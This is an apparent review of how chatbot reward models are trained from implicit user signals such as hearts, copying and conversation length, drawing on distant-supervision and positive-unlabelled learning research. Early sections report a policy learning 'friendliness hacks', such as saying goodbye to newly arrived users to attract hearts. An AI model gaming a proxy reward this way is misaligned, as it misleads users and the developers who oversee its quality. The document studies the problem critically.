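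3. Among equally good responses, every one has the same chance of a heart. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. An equally good answer to a tax question is presumably much less likely to get one. In the data of Nie and colleagues, the ratio of positive to negative labels varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could score well by recognising the use instead of judging the response.

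4. A heart means that the response was good. Hearts are clearly positive, which is one reason the team chose them, but they can express affection, thanks or goodbye. None of these tells a developer whether an answer was accurate.

5. Hearts continue to mean the same thing after the policy has learned to attract them. In the old logs, "bye" was a fair sign that a conversation had ended well. It became a much weaker sign once the policy had started saying it to people who had just arrived.

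### The case for the method, and its limits

Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy for satisfaction and do not claim that they measure it directly. Because annotators may not share users' priorities, they argue for using hearts. They also found that the heart and helpfulness scores generally rose together, so they see the two goals as mostly compatible. They consider the moderate variant a healthy balance and recommend trying several weights to find such a balance.

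The correlation of 0.95, their strongest evidence, suggests that a developer can use the heart model in a more limited way, to estimate before release whether users will give a new model more or fewer hearts than the current one. The team proposes blocking releases that would do worse, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. They warn that the heart model alone would put too much weight on positive tone. This use is less risky than training against the heart model, because the correlation was measured on ten versions that had not learned to exploit it.

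They acknowledge that "friendliness hacks", their term for the farewells and similar habits, set a hard limit on how much weight hearts can have as a training target, and that getting rid of them entirely remains an open problem. One fix they suggest but have not tested is to reward a high heart score only if the helpfulness score is also high. A farewell would then still earn a reward if the user was leaving, but not if the user had just said hello.

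Heart reactions also make oversight harder. Researchers who write instructions for annotators know roughly what they are rewarding, but when users decide what earns a reward, researchers have to work it out afterwards. The team discovered the change in tone by reading samples and running a sentiment classifier, and they say this approach does not scale and would miss subtler changes.

In Meta's later work on characters, Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user actions were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. One reason, which closely resembles the "bye" result, was that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They relied mainly on a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Of the user actions they had tried, they kept only thumbs-up reactions and whether the user replied within ten minutes,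 and they used these only to help rank responses for rejection sampling.

Another response to the problem is to combine many actions so that no single one dominates. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) does this for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The paper's model predicts 39 measures of user behaviour, including appreciation, complaints, new insights and return visits, 26 of which have positive or negative weights in the reward.

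In simulated conversations, rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted retention. But it led the simulated users to write shorter messages, which the team interpreted as people confiding less. Rewarding longer messages instead drew out more distress and rumination. The combined reward avoided both problems in simulation, and a policy trained on it increased retention in a live test.

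That result is encouraging, but Han and colleagues were attracted to user feedback partly because they wanted users, instead of researchers, to define a good response. Although users supplied the data at Slingshot AI, the developers decided which behaviours to encourage or discourage.

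## Positive labels on the wrong item

Some sources label a group when the developer needs a label for each member. Freebase, for example, records facts about pairs of names, but a relation extractor learns from the individual sentences that mention them. A reward model scores single responses, and a thumbs-up at the end of a chat may rate the whole conversation. Copying the group's label to every member wrongly labels some of them positive, which raises the false-alarm rate f.

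### How often a sentence gets the wrong label

Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often this happens in relation extraction. For each of three common Freebase relations, they sampled 100 matching sentences from Wikipedia and 100 from the New York Times, and checked whether each sentence expressed the relation. About 13% of the Wikipedia sentences and 31% of the Times sentences did not. Hoffmann, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations*, made a similar check on Times articles and found far more errors.

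| Sentences that do not express the relation | Wikipedia (Riedel and colleagues) | New York Times (Riedel and colleagues) | New York Times (Hoffmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 20% | 38% | 59% |
| Place of birth | 20% | 35% | 88% |
| Location contains | 10% | 20% | 49% |

The three Wikipedia rates average nearly 17%, so the published 13% looks too low. The gap between the two checks of the Times is harder to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues may have judged more strictly, or their sentences may have been worse. Either way, the rate can exceed 31%.

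The Times does worse than Wikipedia because it is further from the source of the labels. Much of Freebase came from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, and an article about a person usually states the same facts in its text. News articles report events, and people are mostly involved in events in their own country, so a reporter often names a person and a country together without mentioning citizenship.

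These errors can teach a classifier a false pattern. Freebase lists Roger McNamee as a founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners, and a Times article calls him "a managing director at Elevation Partners". If a program labels every sentence containing both names as an example of founding, a classifier trained on those labels will count "a managing director at" as evidence of founding a company. It may then label a director as the founder of a company that somebody else started.

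### At least one sentence

Riedel and colleagues weakened the assumption that every sentence expresses the relation, and assumed only that at least one does. This is multi-instance learning, in which examples come in groups called bags. A bag is positive if it contains at least one positive example and negative if it contains none. Here, each bag holds all the sentences that mention the same pair of names.

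The model has a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether each sentence expresses the relation. If Freebase links the two names, training accepts any combination of answers with at least one yes. If it does not, training penalises every yes. Among the 1,000 relations each system ranked highest, precision was 91% with this weaker assumption and 87% with the stronger assumption that every sentence expresses the relation. The improvement was much larger for company founders, where precision in the top 100 rose from 45% to 72%.

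A simple formula for combining the sentences in a bag is the noisy-or. If sentence i has probability pᵢ of expressing the relation, and the sentences are independent, then

P(at least one expresses it) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

*Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction* (Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2012) used this formula to rank the relations its system extracted, but a developer can also use it as a training target. Suppose the relation is "founder of" and the bag holds three sentences about Steve Jobs and Apple. The example comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, but the probabilities are invented. The last two columns show how strongly training raises each sentence's score.

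| Sentence | Current probability | If every sentence is positive | If at least one is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs was founder of Apple. | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne founded Apple. | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| Steve Jobs is CEO of Apple. | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.002 |

The noisy-or probability is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.98. When every sentence counts as positive, the upward push on a score is 1 − pᵢ, so the wrong sentence, the one about the CEO, gets the strongest push. With the noisy-or, the push is proportional to pᵢ, so that sentence's score barely changes.

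This only works once the classifier tends to give the right sentences higher probabilities. If all three probabilities were equal, all three pushes would be too. The difference has to come from other bags, where "founded" appears often in sentences about founders and rarely elsewhere.

### Pairs with several relations

Steve Jobs was both a founder and the CEO of Apple, but Riedel and colleagues' model allows only one relation per pair of entities. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 18.3% of the Freebase facts matching sentences in the 2007 New York Times involved pairs with more than one relation.

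In their system, each sentence expresses one relation or none, and a pair has a relation if at least one of its sentences expresses it. The sentence about the CEO can therefore support "CEO of" while the other two support "founder of". The system's F-score on a hand-labelled sample of sentences was 60.5%. It fell to 40.3% when they instead turned each fact into a separate training example, so that the same sentences appeared with conflicting labels.

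Surdeanu and colleagues added a second layer that learns which relations tend to occur together. Without it, their system predicted that Mexico City both lies in Mexico and contains it. With it, the system learned that two places seldom have both relations and dropped the false one. For pairs with at least ten mentions, the layer raised precision from 56.1% to 64.8%, while recall, the share of true relations found, stayed about the same. The F-score rose only from 41.1% to 42.6%, and a strong version of the older method, which labels every sentence, already reached 40.0%.

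Similarly, a user may copy one answer in a conversation and complain about another. A single label for the whole conversation would lose that distinction.

### Bags of one and bags with nothing right

With only one sentence in the bag, the noisy-or probability is p₁, and the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the sentence's score is 1 − p₁, the same as if the developer had labelled the sentence directly. Riedel and colleagues acknowledge that if the only sentence about a founder calls that person a director, their method still treats "director of" as a sign of founding.

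Bags with only one sentence are common. According to Surdeanu and colleagues, only 46.4% of the related pairs in the Times training data have more than one mention. Li, Long and colleagues (2019) report in *Self-Attention Enhanced Selective Gate with Entity-Aware Embedding for Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction* that up to 80% of all training bags hold a single sentence. They read 100 of these single-sentence bags and found that 35 had the wrong label.

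Many systems of that period used attention, which gives the sentences in a bag weights that add up to 1, so a lone sentence always gets the full weight, however poor it is. Li and colleagues instead used a gate, which gives each sentence its own value between 0 and 1, so a lone sentence can count for little. In a test with one sentence per pair, average precision was 89.3% with the gate and 85.1% without it.

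Larger bags may also contain no correctly labelled sentence. *Cross-relation Cross-bag Attention for Distantly-supervised Relation Extraction* (2018) reports a hand check of 100 bags containing 483 sentences, in which 31 bags had none. At-least-one training still credits a sentence in such a bag, usually the one the model already scores highest. To address this, the paper combines bags for the same relation and gives more weight to the better ones, which helps only if other bags contain good examples.

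### From conversations to responses

In a chat log, the conversation is the bag and each response is a member. How long the user stayed and whether they came back the next week describe the conversation or the user, not any one response. Users may also intend a reaction at the end for the whole exchange, as with Meta's hearts.

As with Freebase, a label is less reliable when its source is further from the item being labelled. A request to regenerate an answer comes straight after that answer and concerns only it, but when a user returns a week later, many other things that happened in between may explain the return.

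Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, were early to turn conversation length into labels for responses. Their rule for Chai, an app where people chat with characters, labels the last K responses of a conversation 0 and all earlier ones 1, on the theory that the last few drove the user away. With K = 1, a response is labelled 1 if the user sends another message. They trained a reward model on these labels, and the app showed the highest-scoring of four candidate responses.

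With 12 million training examples, the average conversation became 50.9% longer than without a reward model. Setting K to 2 worked better than 1, but raising it to 4 or 8 brought no further benefit. The team also tried labelling a response bad if the user asked for it to be regenerated. A 30-day test compared the two kinds of label and their combination, with these changes relative to no reward model:

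| Event the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points. Labels based on regeneration, which clearly identify the rejected response, increased retention twice as much as labels based on continuation, even though conversations hardly got longer. This fits the idea that a label is more useful when it is attached to the right response, but it doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of label also measure different things.

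In another of the team's experiments, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by about 6%. A user who leaves because the app is slow still gives the last response a negative label.

Meta's users tended to give farewells hearts, a positive label, but Chai's rule with K = 1 always labels the final farewell in a conversation negative. Neither label depends on whether the farewell was appropriate.

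Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, stayed closer to the response by relying mainly on the user's next message. They used 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and tried several labelling rules, such as counting a response as good if the user replied at all, if the reply had at least 20 words, or if it sounded joyful and had at least five words. For each rule, they trained a classifier on the resulting labels and used it to pick the best of 20 candidate responses.

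Crowdworkers preferred responses picked by predicting 20-word replies in 43% of comparisons and BlenderBot's ordinary responses in 31%, with the rest tied. For joyful replies, the split was 36.5% to 27%. Predicting whether the user would reply at all, which is Chai's rule with K = 1, brought no improvement (32% to 33%). It also raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5%, according to a language model's grades, while predicting joyful replies halved that share. Whether a reply indicates quality is a separate problem from which response gets the label.

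The team also tried labels based on everything the user wrote in the rest of the conversation, but dropped them because the best classifier predicted them with less than 60% accuracy. It makes sense that one response is a poor predictor of the next twenty messages. But the difference from next-message labels is not sharp, since accuracy for those ranged from 60% to 76%.

### Five turns and one reaction

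Suppose a user wants a spreadsheet formula, gets five responses and gives a thumbs-up at the end. The developer treats the thumbs-up as a rating of the whole conversation. The table, which again uses invented probabilities, shows how much each rule raises each response's score.

| Response | Current chance that it is good | Every turn is positive | At least one turn is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
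| 1. Asks which column holds the dates | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 2. Gives a formula that produces an error | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| 3. Corrects the formula | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
| 4. Explains how to copy it down the column | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 5. Wishes the user a good day | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.011 |

Labelling every turn positive raises the score of the broken formula the most. Over many conversations, similar responses should also appear in ones that end badly, and those negative labels may outweigh this positive one. But if users usually stay until the chatbot has fixed its mistake, broken formulas will keep getting positive labels.

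The at-least-one rule avoids that error but provides very little training signal. The noisy-or probability is already 0.986, so little is left to correct. Of the 32 ways to mark five responses as good or bad, the rule excludes only the one in which all five are bad. The small update that remains is largest for the farewell, because it already had the highest score. Multiplying all the updates by 100 would speed up training without changing which response benefits most.

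A sincere thumbs-up after a practical task usually means that at least one of the turns was good. But users also thank a chatbot out of politeness, or react happily after solving the problem themselves, and then the bag may contain no good turns. The 31 empty bags in the Times data are a reason for caution, although we shouldn't expect the same rate in chat logs.

Multi-instance learning assumes that every member of a negative bag is negative. This is reasonable for sentences that mention two unrelated names, since no sentence should express a relation the two don't have. The assumption is less safe for complaints. A thumbs-down on a conversation may come from one bad answer among four good ones, so it is more natural to assume that at least one turn was bad.

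Unlike most newspaper sentences, responses also depend on each other. The third response is valuable partly because the second one failed. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats a whole sequence of actions as a bag and each step as a member with an unseen reward. It drops the usual assumption that people judge each step independently, so it suits conversations better than the noisy-or does.

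### Dividing the credit

Developers still commonly give every turn the same label when they train a policy on conversations. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the policy produces several conversations from the same starting point, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The method in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) can use a separate reward for each turn, but it copies the score for the whole dialogue to every turn if that is the only score available.

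Comparing alternative responses at each turn would be more precise, but each alternative leads to a different conversation. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support chatbots, notes that the number of conversations needed would grow exponentially with conversation length. Its method instead combines each turn's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it. *EIBench* (2026) takes turn-level rewards from a simulated user whose emotional state the simulator updates after every reply. This identifies replies that made things worse even when the conversation ended well, but real logs don't record the user's emotional state after each reply.

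Another option is to ask a language model to divide a single score among the turns of a conversation. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) notes that people can easily rate a whole session, but the usual training methods need a signal for each turn. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), researchers used video calls between people, which averaged 159 turns, and a survey question about how positive the listener had felt. They gave a language model the transcript and the score and told it to distribute the score over the speaker's turns. They then trained a smaller reward model on the result.

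The reward model's scores summed to totals much closer to the survey ratings than those from older methods. This doesn't show that the credit went to the right turns, because very different sets of scores can have the same total. When the language model saw only text, the resulting rewards were no higher for turns that drew a positive facial expression from the listener. Adding descriptions of the listener's face and voice slightly improved the match between rewards and positive expressions.

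Human judges provide better evidence. When asked which chatbot they would talk to again, they chose the one trained this way, with those descriptions included, 21% of the time. They chose the untrained model 16% of the time, and a model trained with an older method of dividing the score 2% of the time. An earlier system with hand-designed rules got 23%, so the language model's main advantage was that nobody had to write the rules. The researchers also warn that small changes to the prompt can considerably change how the language model divides the score.

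Recommender systems have a similar problem, since a person may see dozens of items before doing anything valuable. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest gives a recommended image credit for what the user does later in the session:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, such as saving or downloading an image, r₂ is the value of the one after that, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces credit for later actions. If γ is 0.8, a save three steps later gets 64% of the credit for an immediate one. In a live test, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%, so the rewards were useful on average. But γ depends only on the number of steps, so an image the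 user barely noticed gets as much credit as one that inspired the save, if both came the same number of steps before it.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that label placement matters. They trained customer-service agents with GRPO, keeping the reward for completing the task but adding credit based on the user's next message. What the agent had just done received +1 if the user confirmed something or supplied requested information, and −1 if the user challenged it or asked for clarification. Average success across nine task sets rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model, with the largest gains in telecom support.

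When Zhao and colleagues shifted each reaction by one step, so that it no longer matched the actions just before it, the gain disappeared. They ran this check only once, on the smaller model, but they changed only the position of the reactions. However, the users were simulated, and the simulator reported privately whether it was confirming, challenging or doing something else. With real users, a developer would have to infer this from their words, and some of the −1s would be unfair to the agent, for example when a user changed their mind.

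## Treating the absence of an action as a negative label

Positive labels can be missing as well as misplaced, and missing ones lower the hit rate h. Labels go missing when a program treats a fact absent from a database as false, or when a developer labels a response 0 because nobody gave it a heart.

### Facts missing from Freebase

Min, Grishman and colleagues (2013), in *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction with an Incomplete Knowledge Base*, measured how much Freebase left out. Freebase had no birthplace for 93.8% of the people it listed, no nationality for 78.5% and no parents for 98.8%. They treated all three as attributes that every person must have, so each gap is a missing fact.

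They then checked how these gaps affect training data. From each of two training sets, they took 200 pairs of names that the database did not link, and read every sentence mentioning each pair. In 8.5% of the pairs from the first set and 11.5% from the second, at least one sentence expressed a relation. One such sentence describes Juan Maldacena as "a theoretical physicist born in Buenos Aires", and a program would use it as a negative example for birthplaces.

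Unlinked pairs outnumbered linked ones by 134 to 1 in the first set and 37 to 1 in the second, so even these small percentages mean about 11 missed positives for every pair with a positive label in the first set and 4 in the second. The hit rate was therefore at most about 8% in the first set and 19% in the second. These figures are rough because the samples contained only 17 and 23 missed positives, but missed positives clearly outnumbered labelled ones.

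The usual remedy was to discard most of the negatives. Developers working with the second set kept only 5% of the unlinked pairs, which reduced the missed positives from about 4 per labelled pair to about 0.2. But if they chose the 5% at random, 11.5% of the negatives they kept were still wrong. Discarding negatives at random, like giving more weight to rare positive labels, changes the cut-off but not the ranking.

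Adjusting the cut-off can still help a relation extractor. In *Looking Beyond Label Noise*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that labelling errors and the uneven coverage of databases change how often each relation appears in the training data. Correcting for this with a small set of human labels improved F-scores by up to 23%. A reward model would gain little from the same correction, because adding a constant to every response's score does not change their ranking.

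A stricter rule for negatives addresses the errors more directly. Surdeanu and colleagues describe earlier systems that treated a pair as negative only if the database listed a different answer. If Freebase lists Philadelphia as Chomsky's birthplace, then Chomsky and Boston can be a negative example. If it lists no birthplace, the pair gets no label. Min and colleagues point out that this rule fails when a relation can have several answers, such as employer. A similar rule for user logs might count an uncopied answer as negative only if the user copied another answer to the same request, but few log entries would qualify.

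Min and colleagues instead treated the true label of each unlinked pair as unknown. Their system repeatedly relabels the unlinked pairs most likely to be positive, until positives reach a preset share of the data, and then retrains. They set this share to 25% by tuning on human-labelled examples, because they could not get it from the database. The system beat three earlier ones at almost every level of recall.

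In *Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction*, Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2013) let their system extract facts that Freebase lacked, with a fixed penalty for doing so. Accuracy on human-labelled sentences, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, rose by 17%. The gain grew to 27% when they varied the penalties, partly according to how well known the people or places were. Freebase is unlikely to lack a true fact about Barack Obama, but it may well lack one about Donald Parry, a rugby league player of the 1980s. Part of the improvement probably comes from recognising that missing facts are not spread evenly, and missing user actions are likely to be uneven too.

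### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Researchers call this situation positive-unlabelled learning. Some examples are known positives, and the rest are a mix of positives and negatives. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey by Bekker and Davis, explains that an example may lack a label because it is negative or because the labelling process missed it. Nobody can tell which from the data alone, so every method has to make an assumption.

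The simplest assumption comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that every positive example has the same chance, c, of receiving a label, and that negative examples never receive one. If q(x) is the chance that response x is good, and the label is copying, then

P(user copies x) = c × q(x)

This is the earlier noise equation with f set to zero and h set to c, so a classifier trained to predict copying again ranks responses correctly. A developer can recover the probability that a response is good by dividing the classifier's prediction by c. If c is 0.2 and the classifier predicts that 12% of users will copy a response, the chance that the response is good is 0.12 / 0.2, or 60%.

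Elkan and Noto also show how to use an uncopied response in training. In the example, the chance that such a response is good is (0.6 × 0.8) / 0.88, or about 55%. The response therefore enters the training set twice, as a positive with weight 0.55 and as a negative with weight 0.45.

The method estimates c, the share of positives that are labelled, by averaging the classifier's predictions over labelled examples held out of training. In a test on artificial data with 20% of the positives labelled, 20 labelled examples gave an estimate of 0.193. But the calculation assumes that anything with a positive label was certain to be positive, which is a poor assumption for chatbot responses because people disagree about them. If every response satisfies half of its readers and 60% of satisfied readers copy it, the classifier predicts 30% for every response, so the estimate of c is 0.3 instead of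 0.6. Dividing each prediction by 0.3 then gives every response a 100% probability of being good.

### When some good responses attract more copying

A constant c is also implausible for user actions, because people paste code into an editor but have less reason to copy a comforting reply. The action propensity is the chance that a satisfied user acts in a way that the log records, and it can depend on several steps. In a medical example from *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), a disease appears in a patient's record only if a doctor tests for it and then stores the result. Similarly, a user copies a reply only if they need the text elsewhere and don't retype it.

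The table compares a coding answer with a conversational reply. The scores are log-odds, as in the earlier copying example.

| | Coding answer | Conversational reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is good | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that a satisfied user copies it | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that the user copies it | 30% | 4.5% |
| Score fitted to true labels | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Score fitted to copying | −0.85 | −3.06 |

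The conversational reply should score 2.2 above the coding answer, but a model trained to predict copying scores it 2.2 below. This is selection bias, because the good responses that receive positive labels are not typical of good responses in general.

The damage this does depends on which responses the developer compares. If propensity depends only on the prompt, the ranking among responses to the same prompt is still correct. For instance, if users copy 5% of good conversational replies, a reply with a 90% chance of being good has a 4.5% chance of being copied, and one with a 60% chance of being good has a 3% chance. Best-of-N sampling would still choose the better reply.

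Comparisons between prompts lack this protection. If a developer fine-tunes a policy on the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, coding answers will displace conversational ones.

Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, but the size of the gap in their rewards also matters. The two conversational replies have predicted copying rates of 4.5% and 3%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Users would copy two coding answers of the same quality 54% and 36% of the time, a gap of 18 points. If the reward is the predicted probability and the KL penalty is the same for both kinds of prompt, the policy will improve much more at coding than at conversation. A developer can remove this difference by using the logarithm of the probability as the reward. Both gaps are then about 0.41, because ln(0.045 / 0.03) = ln(0.54 / 0.36).

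Neither approach guarantees a correct ranking when propensity differs between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks how to free up disk space. One response gives a command to paste. It is good 60% of the time, and half of satisfied users copy it. Another explains which folders to delete. It is good 80% of the time, but only a tenth of satisfied users copy it. Users therefore copy the first response 30% of the time and the second 8%, so the reward model scores the worse response higher. The order reverses because the first response's advantage in propensity (5 to 1) is larger than the second's advantage in quality (4 to 3).

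Even if propensity depends only on the prompt, a reward model may not learn this. Code appears mostly in answers to coding prompts, so the model could attribute the copying to the code instead of the prompt. It might then favour code for prompts where plain prose would be better.

### Weighting by propensity

Search engines have a version of this problem, because people are more likely to click on results near the top of the page. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for it with inverse propensity weighting. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains that the method assumes a user looks at each result with a probability that depends on its position, and clicks on a result they look at if it is relevant.

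Suppose a developer wants to judge a new ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, with a lower sum being better. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) uses this measure as its example. The developer only knows which results users clicked in the old ranking, so the estimate is

sum over clicked results of (position in the new ranking) / p

If users look at the fourth result only a quarter of the time, a click on it counts four times. In general, a relevant result that users look at with probability p enters the sum with probability p and counts 1/p times when it does, so on average it counts once. Irrelevant results never enter the sum, so the developer doesn't need to identify them.

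This correction is easier in search than in chat. A result's position is separate from its content, and a search engine can measure how position affects clicks by showing the same result in different places. In chat, how likely a user is to copy a response may depend on the response itself.

A classifier also needs negative examples, and weighting the positives does not remove the good responses hidden among the negatives. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, propose a different weighting to solve this. If e is the propensity and p is now the classifier's predicted chance that a response is good, the losses are

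copied: (1/e) × (−ln p) + (1 − 1/e) × (−ln(1 − p))

not copied: −ln(1 − p)

When e is 0.05, each copied reply represents 20 good ones, and the other 19 are logged as negatives. For each copied reply, the formula adds 20 positives and subtracts 19 negatives. On average, a good reply then contributes −ln p to the loss and a bad one −ln(1 − p), as they would with true labels.

The method depends on knowing the propensity e. If the true propensity is 5% but the developer believes it is 2.5%, a good response counts on average as two positives minus one negative. If the developer believes it is 10%, the response counts on average as half a positive and half a negative. Bekker and colleagues expect underestimating e to bias the model more than overestimating it.

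They also developed a method that estimates propensity and class together, and tested it on eight datasets after hiding some of the labels, with propensities from 0.2 to 0.8. It ranked examples significantly better than treating all unlabelled examples as negative, and better than two methods that assume a constant propensity, which sometimes did worse than making no correction. However, they gave their method the attributes that determined the propensity, and a developer with a chat log would have to work those out.

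### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to train reward models without known propensities. They train two small neural networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates the chance that a response is good, and the other the chance that the user acts. Of the four possible groups of responses, only the good ones that the user acts on receive a positive label.

| Group | True label | Action | Observed label |
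|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and the user acts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good, but the user does not act | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, and the user acts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, and the user does not act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth groups look the same in the log because, in the paper's example, "acting" on a bad response means deciding not to copy it.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the method uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied response is to belong to each of the last three groups. It then holds these probabilities fixed and uses them as labels to update both networks. If the networks estimate that a response has a chance q of being good and a propensity e, the chance that it is good although the user did not copy it is

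q(1 − e) / (1 − qe)

For the conversational reply, this is (0.9 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.045), or about 0.90. Training therefore treats the uncopied reply as 90% positive and 10% negative. It treats an uncopied coding answer as only 29% positive, because a user who liked the answer would probably have copied it. Bekker and colleagues use the same formula. When e is constant, it gives the same weights as Elkan and Noto's.

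Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known labels, hiding some of the positive labels to imitate a log of user actions. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The naive method treats every unlabelled response as negative.

| Dataset | True label based on | Naive method | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
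|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM improves on the naive method by a large margin, but the best earlier methods already achieved 83% to 88% of that improvement. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, another method had a smaller average absolute error than ImplicitRM.

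The team then used reward models trained on the safety dataset to train policies with GRPO. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.93 with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best earlier method and 0.84 with the naive method. An AI judge decided which responses were safe.

### Several explanations for the same log

A more basic difficulty is that the log records only how often users copy a response. That rate is the product of quality (the share of responses that are good) and propensity (the share of good responses that users copy), and many pairs of values give the same product. Each row of the next table fits the earlier example equally well. Each cell lists quality first and propensity second.

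| Explanation | Coding answer | Conversational reply |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 50%, 60% | 90%, 5% |
| Satisfied users always copy | 30%, 100% | 4.5%, 100% |
| Every response is good | 100%, 30% | 100%, 4.5% |
| Quality and propensity swapped | 60%, 50% | 5%, 90% |

The naive method implicitly assumes the second row. Bekker and colleagues warn about the third row, where a method that fills in missing labels from its own predictions can reduce its expected loss to zero by predicting that everything is good. The method then treats every user who did not copy the output as satisfied.

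Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that the two factors can be separated if both follow a logistic model, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. Even then, the swapped explanation in the last row is still consistent with the data. To choose between the two explanations, they assume that the weights for quality are larger in total than the weights for propensity. For a reward model, this assumption would be a guess, since the type of response may influence copying more than its quality does.

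ImplicitRM has the same ambiguity. Swapping the outputs of its two networks leaves the training objective unchanged, and both networks have the same structure. If they started with identical weights, they would stay identical, and each would learn the square root of the copying rate. That would be 0.55 for the coding answer and 0.21 for the conversational reply, the same wrong order as before. Networks with different starting weights can reach a different split, but the log contains no evidence that this split is right.

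Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss under true labels. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct, but calculating them correctly requires the true quality and propensity, which the method is meant to learn. The proof therefore doesn't show that training will find the correct estimates.

According to Bekker and colleagues, a developer can avoid this problem if propensity depends on fewer attributes than quality does. For example, if copying depends only on whether a response contains code, the developer can separate responses with code from those without. Propensity is then constant within each group, so the rankings within each group are correct. Comparing responses across groups requires an estimate of c for each group and a further assumption, such as that some responses in each group are certain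 to be good.

This solution works best when propensity depends only on the prompt, but in that case the responses to each prompt are already ranked correctly without it. When propensity differs between responses to the same prompt, the developer has to know which features of a response affect copying, and many of them, such as format and length, may also affect quality.

Propensity may also depend on things the log does not record, such as whether the user is in a hurry. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a test for constant propensity and warns that modelling becomes impossible if labelling depends on unobserved variables. This matters most when those variables are related to quality. For example, if impatient users copy less and also judge responses more harshly, action and preference would not be independent for a given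 response, and ImplicitRM's assumption that they are would be false.

A more direct way to measure propensity is to pick responses at random, copied or not, and ask users whether each one was good. If 50 out of 100 users liked a coding answer and 30 of those 50 had copied it, the propensity is 60%. Conversational replies would need a much larger sample because so few users copy them. Users who answer the question may also differ from those who ignore it, but the survey would still provide information that the log doesn't contain.

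### How far the experiments test ImplicitRM

The experiments took their true labels from existing datasets rather than real user logs, although several members of the team work for Xiaohongshu, a social media company. In one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had supplied the ratings. To imitate missing actions, the team hid positive labels at random until a chosen share remained, so every good response had the same chance of keeping its label, regardless of its content.

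This is Elkan and Noto's constant-propensity assumption, not the problem that ImplicitRM is meant to solve. The simulation gave good and bad responses different chances of an action, but bad responses received a 0 either way. No test combined code that users copy often with conversation that they rarely copy.

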